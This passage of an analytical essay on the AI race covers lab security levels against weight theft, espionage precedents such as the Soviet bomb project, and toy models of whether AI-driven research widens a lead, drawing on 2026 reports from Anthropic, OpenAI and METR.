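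Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a matching scale for research methods, which are harder to protect. A laboratory can keep its weights on a few servers, but its methods are spread across documents, messages and its staff's memories. It could therefore reach level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its methods.

### How secure the laboratories are

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had applied a stricter security standard to its model Claude Opus 4. It designed the standard to stop most criminal groups and corporate spies, but not a state programme that targets Anthropic specifically. The standard is close to RAND's security level 3.

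Outside security assessments from late 2026 similarly placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The report relied on two unnamed people, Reuters could not confirm it, and neither company immediately commented. If the report is right, by RAND's definitions neither company can count on stopping even the routine operations of a leading state. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker claims that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, which RAND's level 2 already rules out.

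Improving security takes about as long as the lead it is meant to protect. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls and estimates that a developer could introduce them within 6 to 12 months. Higher security levels take longer. Arnold (2025) argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while AI advances in months. A laboratory that starts trying to keep out foreign states only when it has almost built advanced AI will probably be too late.

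### Thefts so far

No laboratory or government has publicly confirmed that a foreign state stole the weights of a leading closed model. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since the thief would keep quiet and the victim might not know. Weights have leaked in other ways. In March 2023 somebody posted Meta's LLaMA online after Meta had given it to selected researchers, and in January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked.

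Companies don't always disclose a theft when they discover one. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions. OpenAI told its employees but not the public, because it believed the hacker was a private individual and had not taken information about customers.

In the best-documented case, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Ding then founded a company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for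 training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about replicating and upgrading Google's computing platform.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had intended to help the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The trade-secret convictions stood, and in September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison.

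There is no public evidence that Ding's files advanced Chinese AI by even a month. Zhisuan would still have needed chips and a factory able to make them. But a disorganised employee took hundreds of files from one of the world's largest technology companies over the course of a year, so a competent intelligence service could presumably take more.

### What spies gave the Soviet bomb project

The Soviet atomic programme is the best historical measure of how much time theft can save. British secrets reached Moscow from 1941, and Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, used them to decide which lines of research to pursue. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, handed over a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist there, separately passed on information about the same design. The bomb that the Soviet Union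 tested in August 1949 was nearly a copy of the American one. Soviet physicists also had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, but did not test it until 1951.

The spies could not supply uranium, or the reactors that turn it into plutonium. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway concluded that uranium supply was the main factor in how long the Soviet project took after 1945. He thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. In 1951, the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that Fuchs and three other spies had advanced the Soviet project by at least 18 months.

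Espionage saved the Soviet Union between a year and a half and about three years, according to these estimates. The United States tested its first bomb 49 months before the Soviet Union did, so espionage removed between a quarter and two fifths of the lead the United States would otherwise have had.

Stolen AI methods resemble the bomb design the Soviets stole, and chips resemble the uranium they still needed. If China is short of chips, stealing methods might therefore close only part of its gap with the United States. Stolen weights have no real counterpart in the 1940s. They would be more like a finished bomb that the thief could copy, so the Soviet case may understate the effect of stealing them.

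### The theft in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, China steals the weights of Agent-2 in early 2027. Agent-2 is the best model of OpenBrain, a fictional American company. DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company, begins to use the stolen model for AI research. The American government tightens security at OpenBrain and approves cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little immediate damage. OpenBrain builds better models, but by the autumn DeepCent is only about two months behind.

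The theft in the story is a plausible way for a rival with less compute to stay close to the leader without overtaking it. The story is not evidence that such a theft is likely, because both the theft and its consequences are invented. *Situational Awareness* goes further and suggests that a thief willing to take less care could use the stolen model to reach superintelligence first.

### Security compared with speed

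If t is the chance of a theft and L′ is the lead that remains after one, the preferred side's chance of being first is

P = (1 − t) × Φ(L / σ) + t × Φ(L′ / σ)

The inputs here are again invented. The preferred side leads by seven months, σ is twelve months, and there is a 50% chance of a theft that cuts the lead to one month. The preferred side then has a 62.7% chance of being first, compared with 72.0% if theft were impossible. The next table shows how changes in speed and security would affect that chance.

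| Policy | Gain in the chance of being first | Average date of first arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up by 3 months, retaining all of it unless there is a theft | 3.9 points | 2.6 months sooner |
| Halve the chance of theft to 25% | 4.7 points | 0.6 months later |
| Do both | 10.5 points | 1.9 months sooner |

Halving the chance of theft helps the leader slightly more than a three-month speedup does. It also makes advanced AI arrive a little later, because the rival benefits from theft less often. The two policies reinforce each other. The speedup adds 5.8 points when the chance of theft is 25%, but only 3.9 points when it is 50%, because half the time the rival takes what the leader gained.

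The estimate for speed assumes that going faster doesn't make theft more likely. If a longer lead made the rival try harder to steal, and the chance of theft rose from 50% to 65%, the preferred side would gain nothing by speeding up.

Speed looks much better if a theft takes only part of the lead. Suppose it removes 30%, which is within the range for the Soviet bomb. Gaining three months then adds 7.0 points, while halving the chance of theft adds only 1.5. Someone who thinks chips will limit what a thief can do has a reason to put speed first, but someone who fears the theft of a nearly finished system should put security first. The comparison also ignores cost, and nobody knows whether gaining three months would cost less than halving the chance of theft.

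### When security slows the leader

The main argument against strict security is that it slows the leader's own research. RAND acknowledged in its 2024 report that security level 4 requires sacrificing much more productivity and convenience than the levels below it. At level 5, a laboratory would keep weights on a network with no outside connection except when serving customers, and RAND thought that protecting models in commercial use would need new technology. A laboratory that withdrew its models from sale until that technology existed would lose revenue it could have spent on chips.

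Protecting methods interferes even more with daily work. At the highest security level that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, researchers would work only at approved sites, accept limits on travel and perhaps live on site. Nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive areas, which would be a serious handicap because researchers often combine ideas from several areas. The experts the team consulted mostly agreed that such rules would be burdensome, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

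Staff would also need government clearance or something equivalent. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours. American laboratories that excluded many of them would lose skilled people, some of whom might go to work for the rival.

The Manhattan Project faced the same problem. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each scientist to know only what his own job required, and the physicist Leo Szilard complained that this delayed the work. At Los Alamos, J. Robert Oppenheimer insisted that scientists be free to discuss the bomb with each other. This helped them solve problems together, but it also let Fuchs learn about far more than his own calculations.

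With the invented inputs, halving the chance of theft stops being worthwhile if it delays the preferred side by more than about 2.1 months. A one-month delay would still leave a gain of 2.5 points, while a three-month delay would cause a loss of about two points. For a project with 30 months to go, a 2.1-month delay means research is 6 to 7% slower. Rules that kept researchers from sharing ideas could easily slow it more than that.

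Better design might reduce how much security slows research. RAND suggests letting researchers use the weights through restricted software that makes copying difficult, instead of denying them access. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at detailed requirements for level 5, calls for standards that protect data centres while preserving as much productivity as possible. No laboratory is known to have worked at that level, so any estimate of the slowdown is a guess.

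The burden of the lower security levels is easier to judge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the first two levels to be little trouble, with noticeable restrictions beginning at level 3. A laboratory below level 3 can therefore make many security improvements without slowing down much, though these would not keep out a determined state.

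## Whether AI that does AI research widens a lead or closes it

A lead of a few months could matter much more once AI systems do most AI research. In a process called recursive self-improvement, better systems would speed up the research that produces still better systems, and the side that started first might extend its lead. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, some people use the term for any feedback of this kind, and others only if AI improves itself without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the stricter definition and concludes that "we are not there yet".

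Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu quote him in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

### How strong the feedback has to be

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when the feedback would keep accelerating progress without any more people or chips. Better AI adds to research effort, more effort makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms produce better AI from the same compute. The acceleration sustains itself if

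return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They set it at 1, because both seem to have tripled each year. For the last term, their estimate implies that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Gaining one more point therefore requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient, and research effort has to grow by the same percentage to keep progress from slowing. So the feedback sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

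Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic offered when it launched its coding agent in February 2025, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9% a point. They think the engineers very probably overestimated, and faster engineering speeds up only part of the research. But 9% is an average, and the gain per point could have risen recently. If the whole gain had come with the last eight points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold.

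Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition. He divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress gets harder, and improvements amplify themselves if the ratio is above 1. In his basic model, spending more on research speeds everything up but leaves the ratio unchanged. So a side that races by spending more would reach a self-amplifying stage sooner if there is one, but the spending would not create one. Weaker feedback can still speed progress. In one of his illustrative runs, the ratio never reaches 1, but AGI arrives 2.7 years sooner than it would without feedback.

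### A lag in months and a gap in capability

If AI that does AI research speeds up progress, a lead can grow in capability while staying the same in months. Capability has recently risen by about 15 points a year on Epoch's index, so a follower four months behind is about five points behind. If the pace rose to 60 points a year, the same four-month lag would be a gap of 20 points, which is more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

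Fast progress also lets the follower make the same gains quickly. It would need 16 months to gain 20 points at the old pace, but only four at the new one.

Whether the lead grows or shrinks depends on when the follower speeds up. Suppose the leader is five points ahead in month 0, when its pace rises from 15 to 60 points a year. If the follower builds its own AI researchers, it speeds up four months later, when it reaches the score the leader had in month 0. If it can buy or steal the leader's AI researchers, it speeds up at once. A follower with too few chips may never speed up. The table gives the gap in points and the months the follower will need to reach the leader's present score.

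| Month | Follower builds its own tools | Follower gets the leader's tools at once | Follower never speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 points, 4 months | 5 points, 1 month | 5 points, 4 months |
| 4 | 20 points, 4 months | 5 points, 1 month | 20 points, 16 months |
| 8 | 20 points, 4 months | 5 points, 1 month | 35 points, 28 months |
| 12 | 20 points, 4 months | 5 points, 1 month | 50 points, 40 months |

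If a follower gets the leader's tools immediately, its lag falls from four months to one, because it makes up the missing five points at four times the old speed. A lag measured in month 0 from past releases would still be four months. If a follower builds its own tools, the lag stays at four months however fast progress becomes. Only a follower that never speeds up falls further behind in months.

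A less efficient follower also loses less time when progress is fast. If it takes 25% longer than the leader on each step, its lag grows by four months over a 20-point gain at the old pace and by one month at the new pace.

### What a decisive head start requires

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom made the best-known case that a small head start could be decisive. He argued that if AI went from human level to far beyond it within days, the leading project would probably complete that jump before the next one started it, because rival projects are rarely within days of each other. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 essay that a head start could also be decisive in a slower takeoff. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

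Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) gave the argument an economic basis in a report for the research group Forethought. If each doubling of research input more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, automated researchers can keep accelerating progress even with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later estimated a 60% chance that AI, once it had taken over the research, would make more than three years of progress in one year.

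A head start can become decisive in this way only if research does not get harder too quickly and the leader has enough compute, keeps its advances secret, and continues its research.

In most industries, further progress takes more and more research. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think this is probably true of AI as well, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. AI may also speed up only some of the work. Suppose training has two stages that each use half of the compute, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they cut that stage's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham, 2026) suggests that pre-training, the first stage of building a model, might lag because it takes a long and expensive test to learn whether a change works at scale.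 Agents can more easily improve prompts and the software around a model, where they can test changes cheaply.

Progress in AI research may not carry over to everything else. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress may speed up first on tasks with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics. They add that a system with such narrow skills might still discover a method that helps with everything, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

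A short burst of acceleration could decide a race, but only if it lasts until the leader has advanced AI. If it ends sooner, the follower goes through its own burst a few months later and closes most of the gap in capability.

Compute could limit the feedback because experiments need so much of it. Experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well extra researchers can substitute for experiments, but their results were inconclusive. If they substitute badly, having more chips may matter more than having started first. That would favour the United States over China, but because of its chips rather than its head start. *Foom & Doom 1* describes a possible exception, in which a new and far more compute-efficient type of AI suddenly appears in one place.

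If the leader's advances leak, the rival may accelerate too, and leakage could even start the acceleration. Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to further improvements 0.8 times as large at the same laboratory and 0.3 times as large at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain an acceleration alone, but by Burtsev's method the ratio for the pair is 1.1, so both accelerate. In his simulations, the capabilities of secretive laboratories diverge, and the first laboratory takes 6.1 years to get from AGI to superintelligence. Laboratories that share their advances progress together and take 2.8 years, even with less research effort. He chose the simulations' inputs for illustration, so only the contrast between secrecy and sharing is meaningful.

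Withholding the best model would not stop all of this leakage, because AI companies also sell coding agents, which help speed up their own research.

The leader would also have to keep going when it had the most reason to stop. In his Astral Codex Ten essay on technology races, Scott Alexander writes that everyone he knows who expects a very fast takeoff also expects disaster, because nobody would have time to check one system before it built the next. Aschenbrenner wants the leader to have room to pause for safety work, but that pause could take six months, which would put a leader with a four-month lead two months behind a rival that did not pause. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows that a leading company will sometimes stop.

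### The evidence of 2026

Most of the evidence on how much AI research AI already does comes from the companies that build it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. On Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, which Anthropic used, "leads" is level 4, at which AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Level 5 is full autonomy, which Claude had not reached in any part of the work that Anthropic measured. Anthropic based these figures on its own records, such as Slack messages, and acknowledged that its own models did the rating.

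The index measures who does the work, not how fast research progresses. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. But AI also helps with the rest, because it collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

Direct measures of speed are no easier to interpret. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. According to The Decoder, human code review had become the bottleneck. METR criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys because people find it hard to estimate how much AI speeds them up. It also warned that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automates it.

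In September Anthropic said it had not found a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* reports that the company has since acknowledged it could be advancing twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and reached a similar view. Noahpinion quotes METR's conclusion that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in late 2025, and its guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR had access that other outsiders lack, but it relied on Anthropic's private index of capability, so nobody else can check the result. Several forecasters have since moved their predictions earlier. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

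OpenAI's figures suggest slower progress. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. But Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Still, according to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

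The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks OpenAI's data count against an imminent intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the feedback would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he says he could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger, which AI could reach much sooner. Naam's later post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts in *AI 2027* with the length of real research tasks at OpenAI that AI completes 80% of the time. That length grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicted.

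Naam notes that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so his findings and METR's may each be right about a different company. AI is probably speeding up research noticeably at Anthropic, but no one has shown that the acceleration would continue without more people and chips. In its note on the economics paper, METR says the evidence for each possible bottleneck is not overwhelming and a long, rapid acceleration remains possible. None of these figures covers a Chinese laboratory, so they cannot show whether the feedback is lengthening the American lead.

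### When extra speed would be worth most

If the feedback is strong, a side's lead when the acceleration starts could largely determine who is first. Suppose advanced AI is 40 points away at that point. Reaching it would take 32 months at 15 points a year, but only eight months at 60. If every possible delay shrinks in the same proportion, the uncertainty σ falls from twelve months to three. The table shows the leader's chance of being first, and how that chance changes if the leader gains three more months just before the acceleration starts. It uses the bell-curve rule and assumes that the follower has to build its own tools.

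| Lead at that point | Without acceleration | With acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0%, rising to 59.9% | 50.0%, rising to 84.1% |
| 4 months | 63.1%, rising to 72.0% | 90.9%, rising to 99.0% |
| 7 months | 72.0%, rising to 79.8% | 99.0%, rising to over 99.9% |

In a level race, three extra months add 34 percentage points to a side's chance of reaching advanced AI first if AI speeds up AI research, and ten if it doesn't. A side that is already seven months ahead gains almost no further chance from extra months, because its rival would have too little time left to recover. It could still want a larger gap in capability, and each extra month would add five points to that gap with the speedup, compared with 1.25 without it. These chances are too extreme if AI doesn't shorten some delays, such as waiting for electricity.

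If the rival gets the same tools at once, the leader loses this benefit. The race is shorter, the lead shrinks from four months to one, and σ falls to three months, so the leader's chance of finishing first is 63.1%, the same as without acceleration.

When a side gains extra speed matters, because rivals gradually copy the leader's gains. If half of any extra lead is lost each year, a side that gains three months two years before the acceleration starts has only three weeks of it left when the acceleration begins. In an otherwise even race, its chance of being first rises to 59.9%, compared with 84.1% if it gains the same three months just before the acceleration. Someone who expects strong feedback should therefore save chips and staff for the start of the acceleration if possible, and tighten security beforehand.

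Once the feedback sustains itself, the time it takes to turn an improvement into a better research system may matter more than the amount of research. Burtsev shows that when research is already very fast, the length of this cycle limits how quickly an advantage can grow. At a ratio of 1.5, a small capability gap doubles about every ten months with a six-month cycle, and about every six months with a cycle of three and a half months. Adding researchers would then help less than getting improvements into the next model sooner.

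Such a push would be hard to time. In Burtsev's model the ratio can pass 1 before progress looks any faster, so a side that waits for visible acceleration may start too late. A side that pushes too early brings advanced AI closer and gives its rivals time to copy its gains.
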